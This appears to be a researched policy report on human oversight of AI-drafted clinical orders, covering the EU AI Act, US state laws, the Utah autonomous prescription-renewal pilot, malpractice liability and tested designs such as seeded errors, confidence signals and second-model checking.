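Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, a hospital that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

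Article 14 mostly concerns whether people can review AI output. A regulator could read "effectively" as requiring evidence that oversight works, but the article sets no test or minimum standard of performance. Making reviewers aware of automation bias may not help much, since the physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of AI training and still did worse with flawed advice. The article requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

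Article 14's requirements cover most AI systems that are medical devices, because a device counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. A tool that only transcribes a doctor's orders might not be a medical device, in which case the requirements probably wouldn't apply.

Article 14 doesn't apply to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed the obligations for high-risk AI in medical devices and other regulated products by a year, to August 2, 2028. For high-risk systems in the Act's separate list of sensitive uses, the new date is December 2, 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The regulation also weakened a duty that already applied. Organizations that use AI must now take measures to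 help their staff learn about it, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

Article 14 of the AI Act may never apply in its present form to medical devices. The European Commission can now limit the Act's requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. It has also proposed revising device law in a way that, according to Taylor Wessing, would apply the Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

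### State laws on clinicians and insurers

Several American states have passed laws that say what a professional must do with AI output:

| Law | Who it covers | What the professional must do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120, in force since January 2025 | Health insurers judging whether care is medically necessary | Make the decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances |
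| Texas SB 1188, in force since September 2025 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations | Review all records created with AI to the state medical board's standards, and tell patients about the AI |
| Illinois HB 1806, in force since August 2025 | Therapists and other mental health professionals | Review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates |
| Arizona HB 2175, in force since July 2026 | Health insurers denying care as not medically necessary | Review each denial individually, using independent medical judgment |

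The Texas law is the most relevant to drafted orders, but it isn't clear how far it covers them. The law concerns the use of AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations, so it seems to cover an assistant that recommends a drug based on the patient's record but may not cover one that only records the doctor's own decision. Where the law applies, the practitioner must carry out a review, and simply being able to do so isn't enough. The law doesn't require clinics to measure whether these reviews catch mistakes.

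California's law bars an insurer's AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A professional has to consider the individual patient, so signing a batch of unread denials, a practice former Cigna employees described, would not be enough. The law also requires insurers to review the performance of their AI tools periodically, but not that of the professionals who check the output.

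Arizona's law has the most demanding wording because it also forbids the medical director from relying solely on someone else's recommendation. But independent judgment is hard to verify, especially if a director opens every file and always agrees with the software.

### Prescribing without a clinician

Utah has waived its own rules for the Doctronic pilot, but a state can't waive federal law. In Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*, the law professor Sara Gerke asks whether the renewal system is a medical device under federal law, and whether federal law allows an AI to prescribe at all.

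If the system is a device, it would typically need FDA review even for a pilot. The exclusion for decision support probably doesn't exempt it, because that exclusion covers software that advises a professional, and in the pilot's last phase most renewals take effect before a professional sees them. The federal statute also requires a "practitioner licensed by law" to authorize a refill. Gerke interprets this to mean a licensed human and concludes that the Utah program might be violating federal law.

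Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that they would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The FDA declined to comment on the pilot and said the issue was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, said the agency might defer to the states, as it has on medical marijuana, or eventually require authorization.

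The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let an AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorized it and the FDA approved it, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). The bill went to a House committee in January 2025 and was still a proposal when Gerke discussed it in 2026.

On Gerke's reading, the statute requires a human prescriber but doesn't specify how carefully that person must review the refill. In a different area of drug law, the FDA has recently examined whether a prescriber's sign-off reflected individual judgment. Pharmacies generally may not make what is essentially a copy of an approved drug, but a prescriber can justify a changed version if the change makes a significant difference for a particular patient. In September 2026, the agency sent a warning letter to a pharmacy whose orders contained word-for-word identical justifications.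 According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), the FDA took this as a sign that prescribers had picked prepared text instead of writing about an individual patient. The agency added that when platforms offer menus of such statements, they raise doubt about whether prescribers are judging each patient individually.

The letter shows that a regulator can treat patterns across many signed orders as evidence about how those orders were reviewed. It concerned neither AI nor ordinary prescriptions, so it doesn't make AI-drafted orders unlawful. Applying the same reasoning to them would require care, because two correct prescriptions for the same drug often have identical wording.

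### Who is liable for a wrong draft

No court appears to have ruled on a harmful AI-drafted order, so general malpractice law is the best guide. In the United States, a patient would usually sue the clinician who signed the order and the clinician's employer. The patient would have to show that the clinician took less care than a reasonable colleague would have, and that this caused the harm. The clinician can't avoid responsibility merely because software wrote the draft.

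A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence, and could also be at fault for choosing or running the software carelessly. Suing the vendor is harder because American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, and the vendor can argue that a trained professional was supposed to check the draft.

These rules could leave a patient without compensation. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, at least 13 of 20 physicians missed each error in the drafted replies. If most careful doctors would miss an error, a doctor who misses it may not have been negligent. A court can decide that a whole profession is being careless, but such a case is hard to win. Both the doctor and the vendor could then avoid liability, the doctor because the error was hard to see and the vendor because a doctor was responsible for checking the draft.

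European law is about to make claims against vendors easier. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't negligent, and a doctor's failure to catch the defect doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The patient still has to show that the product was defective, and one wrong draft from a generally accurate system may not be enough to show that.

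If no clinician reviews an order, the company that provides the AI may have to accept responsibility for it. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician.

### Blame without control

Signing an AI-drafted order can put a doctor in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

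A doctor who reviews drafted orders could easily end up in this position. The vendor decides what the draft contains, and the hospital decides how many drafts the doctor reviews and how much time the doctor has for them, but the doctor signs the prescription.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can then make matters worse, because it reassures the public about a faulty system and lets the institution shift responsibility to front-line staff. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works before relying on it. The study covered government decisions, but a hospital could apply the same standard by measuring, before it turns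 the assistant on, what share of errors its reviewers catch.

There are still good reasons to hold the signer responsible. Unlike a vendor, the doctor can ask the patient about a rash, examine them and refuse to sign. Fear of liability also gives the doctor a reason to check the order. Patients benefit from having one identifiable person accountable for their treatment, and a licensing board can discipline a doctor but not a language model. Review can also stop unsafe recommendations, as physicians did with 83% of them in the intensive care simulation.

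That result supports holding doctors responsible when they have first made their own decision. It is a poor argument for blaming a doctor who has a minute to review a renewal, because liability can make the doctor try harder but can't provide a missing test result or a longer appointment.

Holding the doctor responsible also doesn't have to excuse everyone else. If the software showed the creatinine result next to the Bactrim dose and the doctor signed anyway, most of the blame belongs with the doctor. If the software left the result out and the hospital expected doctors to clear each draft in ten seconds, the vendor and the hospital should bear much more of it.

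## Tested and proposed ways to make review effective

Holding doctors responsible for wrong drafts protects patients only if doctors can reliably catch the errors. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that human watchfulness is too unreliable for this. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, add that the approach shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In their example, a specialist judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the tool's output could lead to needless treatment. Overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and risking a lawsuit if the tool was right.

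The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may become less vigilant as they get used to a reliable system. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which even highly motivated people struggled to stay alert to rare events for more than 30 minutes. Watching for a rare event is a more passive task than approving orders one by one, so the limit for doctors could be different.

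The main reply is that hospitals can redesign the task. According to Duke Health's *Comment*, a paper by Davy van de Sande and colleagues accepts that a clinician's involvement isn't enough, but argues that it can be effective if the clinician knows the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it and can intervene in practice. Adler-Milstein and colleagues also suggest design strategies to help clinicians stay vigilant, so the two sides mostly disagree about today's arrangements, not about what is possible.

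Few of the proposed designs have been tried on drafted orders:

| Design | Status | What the evidence concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reminder and colour-coded confidence | Tested with clinicians | Diagnosis of written cases |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's advice | Tested with clinicians | Diagnosis and next steps; animal X-rays |
| Explanations of the AI's advice | Tested with medical students | Choice of drug in exam questions |
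| Patient data displayed beside the draft | Proposed | None for drafted orders |
| Extra step before an override | Simulated | Ratings of depression and trauma |
| Extra step before an approval | Proposed | None for drafted orders |
| Review directed by risk, plus random samples | In routine use, without a comparison group | Mental health coaching |
| Limits on the number of drafts | Proposed | None for drafted orders |
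| Second model as checker | Tested with clinicians | Clinicians' own decisions, not AI drafts |
| Seeded errors | Tested with clinicians | Mammograms |
| Withholding doubtful output | Tested with clinicians | Treatment of breathing failure |

### Colour-coded confidence

The most direct test of a remedy is a trial from Pakistan, posted in June 2026. It followed an earlier trial there, which found that flawed ChatGPT recommendations lowered the scores of AI-trained physicians. In the new trial, Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 72 physicians, also trained in using AI, to work with or without a "nudge". Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

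The nudge had two parts. Physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests at the top of the panel, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Each recommendation also came with a numerical rating and a traffic light. In the trial's registration, Qazi and colleagues explain that three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) would each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and that the average would set the colour. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that but below 100%, and green meant it was 100%. The panel kept its standard safety warning even when the light was green.

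Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The nudge probably helped, but the benefit could be anywhere from slight to large.

The score measures the quality of reasoning, not whether the physician rejected the error, so the result doesn't give a catch rate. It also doesn't show which part of the nudge worked, because the same physicians received both parts. If it was the traffic light, the physicians may not have become more vigilant, because three other readers had already examined the advice and pointed to the doubtful cases. That help is useful, but it is different from making physicians more vigilant.

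The light may also work less well on an AI's own mistakes. The researchers inserted the errors in the trial, so there was no particular reason for the rating models to score them highly. GPT-5.1 may well score its own mistakes highly, and the other two models could share the misconceptions behind them.

Half of the recommendations were wrong, which also makes any warning look more reliable than it would if errors were rarer. Suppose a red light marks 80% of wrong drafts and 10% of sound ones. If half of all drafts are wrong, 89% of red lights will be correct, but if 5% are wrong, only 30% will be. At that rate, doctors might start to dismiss red lights as they dismiss drug-safety alerts.

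### Deciding before seeing the draft

In the intensive care simulation, physicians chose their own dose before they saw the AI's, and they stopped most of the unsafe recommendations. No group in that experiment saw the AI's dose first. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two sequences in a randomized trial with 70 American physicians and a customized version of GPT-4.

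One group of physicians gave the case to the model at the start. The other group answered using ordinary reference sources, then gave the model the case and their answers, read its comments and revised their work. The first group averaged 85%. The second averaged 75% before consulting the model and 82% after. The difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the part most like an order, the first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

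The trial didn't test how well physicians catch errors, so this result is limited evidence against deciding first, which should matter most when the advice is wrong. The researchers planted no errors, and the model alone scored 87%, so a physician who copied it would have done well. When the physicians who decided first revised their work, their score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

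In the trial, a model asked for a second opinion often repeated the physician's diagnoses, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse each case independently first. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) reports that in a sample of 58 cases, the model listed all of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. Software meant to provide an independent opinion should therefore produce it before receiving the doctor's, and keep it hidden until the doctor has decided. An assistant that drafts orders from a recorded visit can't do this, because the doctor's words are its main input.

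Clinicians may not welcome having to record a provisional decision before seeing the AI's advice. In a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, 2022), those who did so considered the advice less useful. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) asked ophthalmologists about three ways to avoid fixing on the AI's answer: examining the original image before seeing any AI output, writing down the reasons for their decision, and considering evidence for the opposite conclusion. The study's title suggests that the main obstacle is lack of time.

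*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes milder versions in which people see the AI's recommendation only on request, wait 30 seconds for it, or receive the explanation without the recommendation. The general approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they settle on an answer. It doesn't always work, and Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which it failed to reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

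For a renewal, a clinic could show the doctor the patient's recent results and ask them to choose "continue", "change" or "stop" before the AI draft appears, rather than asking them to write a full order. The choice would take one click, and the clinic could compare it with the signed order. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Explanations and source data

Explaining the AI's advice to reviewers is a popular remedy, but it has a poor record. In the experiment with Chinese medical students, seeing the AI's reasoning raised accuracy when the advice was right and lowered it when the advice was wrong. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes more generally that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check.

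That last finding is a reason to prefer source data to explanations. An explanation comes from the same system that made the mistake, whereas a creatinine result comes from a laboratory. A link from the Bactrim dose to the result would save the doctor a search, and printing the result beside the dose would also save a click. However, the software would still select which results to display, and if none appeared, a doctor might assume that none mattered.

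How best to present this information is an open question. *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026) calls for studies of how AI should give information to doctors, including how much to provide and whether bullet points work better than short summaries. Doctors could miss a problem if they get too little information or too much.

### Confirmation steps

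A confirmation step requires the clinician to take an extra action before a decision takes effect. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) reports that one such step raised acceptance of an AI's advice by 23 percentage points. A computer program simulated all the psychologists in the study, who reviewed AI ratings of depression and post-traumatic stress based on 276 recorded interviews. They made about 480,000 decisions.

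The increase follows from a rule in the program. For each case, the program calculated the probabilities of accepting, raising or lowering the AI's rating, then chose among these at random. When the confirmation step was on, the rule changed any override whose probability was below a set threshold to an acceptance. It never changed an acceptance to an override, so acceptance could only rise. The 23-point increase therefore depends on the researchers' settings and doesn't predict what a psychologist would do. The program's decision times, nearly all under 0.15 seconds, also don't show how much the step would delay a person.

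Even if real clinicians responded the same way, higher acceptance would not mean better review. The extra step applied to overrides, while accepting the AI's rating took a single click. Suppose Reviewer A drops half of all objections to wrong drafts and half of all objections to sound ones, because each objection requires another click. A's acceptance rate rises from 93% to 96.5%, and the number of wrong orders signed per 1,000 drafts rises from 10 to 30. In some health record systems, refusing a renewal already opens another screen, while approving it doesn't.

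Requiring extra effort from clinicians can be useful when it discourages the more dangerous choice. Cenacchi and colleagues cite hospital systems that reduced inappropriate prescribing by making clinicians justify overriding the software's advice. With an AI-drafted order, the more dangerous choice is usually approving an error. The extra step should therefore come before approval, and only for drugs where a mistake could do serious harm.

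Doctors would probably click a second "Are you sure?" button out of habit, much as they dismiss familiar alerts without reading them. A hospital could instead ask doctors for information they have to look up, such as the patient's latest creatinine clearance before they sign an order for Bactrim. This design is only a proposal, and it would slow down careful doctors too. Such steps can also cause harm by delaying treatment, which is why the trial of a near "hard stop" for warfarin and Bactrim ended early.

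### Choosing which drafts to review

If doctors can't read every draft carefully, a hospital could have them focus on the drafts that need the most attention. *Beyond Benchmarks* proposes that clinicians review only borderline cases, while software accepts outputs predicted to succeed and rejects those predicted to fail. *Balancing Innovation and Control* would match the amount of oversight to the possible harm. A hospital needs to consider both the chance of an error and the harm it could cause, since a 1% chance of a wrong warfarin dose deserves more attention than a 5% chance of a wrong quantity of skin cream.

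Amoei and colleagues propose more specific triggers for review. Some concern the model's behaviour, such as an unsupported citation, agreement with an unsafe assumption, or different answers to the same question across several runs. Others concern the patient, such as a rare, unusual or urgent condition. A trigger is only useful if it picks out drafts that are more likely to be wrong, or whose errors would be more dangerous.

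The largest working example comes from mental health and doesn't involve orders. Scult and colleagues, several of whom work for the US company Grow Therapy, describe its AI coach, which clients use between therapy sessions. Clients had 352,649 conversations with the coach in about ten months, and no clinician approved its replies. One AI model monitored each conversation for danger, and another scored it afterwards for safety, empathy and other qualities.

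Psychologists and social workers then read a subset of the conversations, prioritizing those with safety events and sampling low-scoring and unusually long ones at higher rates. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations as a baseline. They confirmed problems about four times as often in conversations flagged as lower quality as in unflagged ones.

That ratio shows that the scores contain information, but not that flagging finds most of the problems. Suppose the software flags 10% of conversations, and problems are four times as common in those as in the rest. The flagged conversations would contain about 31% of all the problems, and the software would miss the other 69%. Estimating the missed share requires the random sample.

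During the readings, clinicians also noticed that the safety system was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, so the company adjusted its thresholds. They also found that the coach tended to side with the client in disputes with other people. The company traced part of this to how much earlier conversation the model could see, and reduced that amount. Hospital reviewers could find faults in drafting software the same way, such as a tendency to copy an outdated dose.

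Grow Therapy's clinicians read conversations after they took place. If a hospital reviewed low-risk orders this way, the orders would take effect without a signature, as in the last phase of the Utah pilot. A safer first step would be to keep the signature on every order and use sampling to check the doctors' reviews.

### Second readings and limits on volume

A hospital could also have a second clinician review a random sample of approved drafts, as suggested for the Utah pilot. The hospital would then need to judge any disagreements, because the second clinician may be wrong. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* cites a study of AI that extracted hospital quality measures from records. Nearly half of the discrepancies between the AI and the human staff were human errors.

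Second readings are good at exposing serious failures but slow to measure a reviewer's skill. Suppose that each day a department's 20 clinicians review 40 drafts each, 800 in total, and second readers check 8 of the approved drafts. The second readers would find a wrong order about every two and a half days if all the clinicians reviewed like Reviewer B, who changes drafts at random, and about every 12 days if they all reviewed like Reviewer A.

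A simpler measure is to cap the number of drafts each doctor reviews or split the work into shorter sessions. At one to three minutes per renewal, 40 drafts take 40 minutes to two hours, longer than people in the vigilance experiments could stay alert. No trial appears to have tested either approach for drafted orders. A clinic that sets a cap also needs a way to get the remaining drafts reviewed in time, because a patient whose renewal waits until Monday may run out of the drug on Saturday.

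### A second model as checker

Software can check every draft without tiring, but a second checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Amoei and colleagues recommend that a hospital measure this overlap in mistakes on its own cases before adopting a model. Clinicians would first decide each case without AI, and the model would work from the same information. Experts would then judge both answers.

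In their invented example, an audit of 1,000 cases finds that only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. Overall, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5%, or about 0.71%, of cases. The observed 1.5% is 2.1 times as high, so the pair is a weaker safeguard than you would expect from their separate error rates.

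Such an audit needs a very large sample. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting a model if the share of cases in which both the clinician and the model are wrong exceeds 1.2 times the expected share. If the estimate is too imprecise to tell, the hospital has to examine more cases or restrict the model's use. At the error rates in the example, a clinician and a model whose errors are independent would pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could afford to have experts judge 20,000 cases and repeat the work after every major update, so most would have to accept a rougher estimate.

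Some overlap in errors is likely. In a 1986 experiment that Amoei and colleagues cite, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed together much more often than chance would predict, because some inputs are harder than others. A more recent comparison on 2,133 written medical cases found that language models' errors differed more from physicians' errors than from each other's. This suggests that a doctor is a more independent check on an AI draft than a second language model is, provided the doctor hasn't started deferring to the AI.

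The best clinical evidence for an AI checker comes from the Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, where a language model reviewed decisions clinicians had already made. Korom and colleagues calculated that it prevented one treatment error for about every 14 visits. The result may not carry over to a model that checks another model's drafts. Fixed rules, such as one that compares the Bactrim dose with creatinine clearance, may complement a drafting model better than a second model would, because they fail for different reasons. They miss any error that nobody has written a rule for, but fluent wording in a draft doesn't affect their results.

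When a clinician and a model disagree, Amoei and colleagues propose sending the case to a second clinician who works independently. Always siding with either the first clinician or the model would make the other pointless.

### Seeded errors

Airport security offers a precedent for testing reviewers during their ordinary work. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. After responding, the screener sees a message that the weapon was not real. The airport learns what share of these images its screeners catch, and the screeners get practice with objects they rarely see. In medicine, researchers have added mammograms with known cancers to a hospital's routine screening.

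A hospital could likewise plant errors in drafted orders. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which developed a planted-error procedure using an organic chemistry case, recommends establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified copy and then introducing one known error. For orders, a pharmacist might take a correct prescription and double the dose, or remove the blood test that should accompany it. According to the paper, the procedure would need validation with clinical cases before use in patient care.

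The number of seeds depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For a catch rate d and a 95% margin of error E, the approximate number is:

n = 1.96² × d(1 − d) / E²

If the catch rate is near 80%, a hospital that wants to estimate it to within 10 percentage points needs n = 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.01, or about 62 seeds. With 20 clinicians each reviewing 40 drafts a day and one seed for every 100 drafts, the department gets 8 seeds a day and reaches 62 in eight working days.

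One clinician gets a seed every two or three days, so reaching 62 would take 155 working days. Shorter tests of individuals are unreliable, and a hospital's ranking of its doctors on a month of seeds would mostly reflect luck. In 20 working days, a clinician would see 8 seeds. One who catches 80% in the long run would catch five or fewer of them about one time in five, while one who catches only 50% would catch six or more about one time in seven.

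The figure of 62 is correct only if each seed is an independent test. Results from the same doctor are somewhat alike, because some doctors are more careful than others. With a mild correlation of 0.1 between each doctor's results, the department would need about 80 seeds, or ten working days. It would also need a separate set of seeds for each kind of error it wants to measure, because an average of 80% could combine a 95% catch rate for wrong doses with a much lower one for missing blood tests.

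Seeded errors also let a hospital estimate how many drafts are wrong before review. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of seeded errors, and second readings show that 1% of all drafts are wrong and were signed anyway. That 1% is the fifth of errors that reviewers missed, so about 5% of drafts were wrong before review. The estimate is accurate only if seeded errors are as hard to catch as the software's real mistakes, so a hospital should copy errors it has found in past drafts.

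The main danger is that a seed reaches a patient. Software would have to block every signed seed before it reached the pharmacy, but even a blocked seed could affect care. A nurse might act on the unsigned draft, a patient might see it in the online portal, or the doctor might stop another drug because it conflicts with the seed. Placing seeds in the charts of invented patients avoids most of these risks. But family doctors know many of their patients and would soon learn to spot unfamiliar names, so invented patients are better suited to departments that handle renewals for a large population.

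Seeding drafts with deliberate errors can also change how doctors behave. A doctor who suspects a strange order is a test may dismiss it without calling the pharmacy, so the hospital should require the same response to every suspicious draft. If 1% of real drafts are wrong, adding one seeded error per 100 drafts roughly doubles the number of errors doctors see. That may keep them alert, but the measured catch rate would then apply only while seeding continues.

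Clinicians should know that the hospital uses seeds, but not when one will appear. Telling them loses little, because the aim is to measure their review, not to trap them. Consent is harder to get, because employees may not feel free to refuse, particularly if the results could affect their jobs. Reporting only department-wide rates would ease that concern, and it also suits the small number of seeds each doctor sees.

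Seeding an error in a real chart exposes the patient to a small risk for the benefit of others and takes time away from patient care. An ethics committee should at least review the plan, and using invented patients would make consent much simpler.

### What the assistant itself should do

Review is easier when the draft shows where it might be wrong. For the Bactrim order, a well-designed assistant would separate what the doctor said from what the software added:

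| Part of the order | Basis | What the screen should show |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | The doctor said it | Bactrim, with a link to that point in the recording |
| Dose | Creatinine clearance of 24 mL/min | Half the usual dose, with the result and its date |
| Duration | The doctor did not say | A blank field, with the reason |
| Allergies | Nothing on the list | "None recorded: ask the patient", not "No allergies" |
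| Clotting test | Warfarin on the medication list | A suggested test, marked as the software's addition |

Missing or outdated data needs a visible label because doctors can't react to a problem they don't notice. For example, a label beside the drafted dose should show when the creatinine result is missing or two years old. Without it, the draft looks the same as one based on yesterday's result.

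The assistant's stated confidence should also match its accuracy. If it is well calibrated, about 95% of the drafts it marks as 95% certain will be right. A hospital can test this by checking a sample of drafts at each confidence level. Besides being calibrated, the confidence has to be lower for drafts that are more likely to be wrong, and preferably for the specific field in doubt. If the assistant marked every draft as 95% certain and 95% of them were right, it would be perfectly calibrated, but reviewers couldn't use the number to decide which drafts to check.

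Goodman and Morgan argue that current AI is much worse at admitting uncertainty and knowing when to ask for help than at passing medical exams. They add that, without pressure from regulators, companies may lack incentives to train more cautious systems. A product that leaves more fields blank will look less capable in a demonstration, even if it is safer.

Leaving a field blank also has risks. In the experiment reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 259 American clinicians chose treatments for patients with severe breathing problems. On decisions where the AI was likely to mislead them, they were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% with its inaccurate predictions. Replacing those predictions with the message "the model defers to you" for another group restored part of the lost accuracy, but these clinicians left more patients without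 treatment they needed than they did when working without AI.

The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that the message meant only that the AI was withholding its view. Some may still have taken it as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. A doctor could similarly misread a blank field in a drafted order and conclude that no blood test is needed because the software didn't suggest one.

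The message in the experiment gave no reason why the AI had abstained. A blank dose field could show a reason, such as "No kidney function result since March 2024", with a button to order the test. This would give the doctor something specific to do, and the software could block signing until someone had filled in the dose. Whether this would avoid the undertreatment seen in the experiment is untested.
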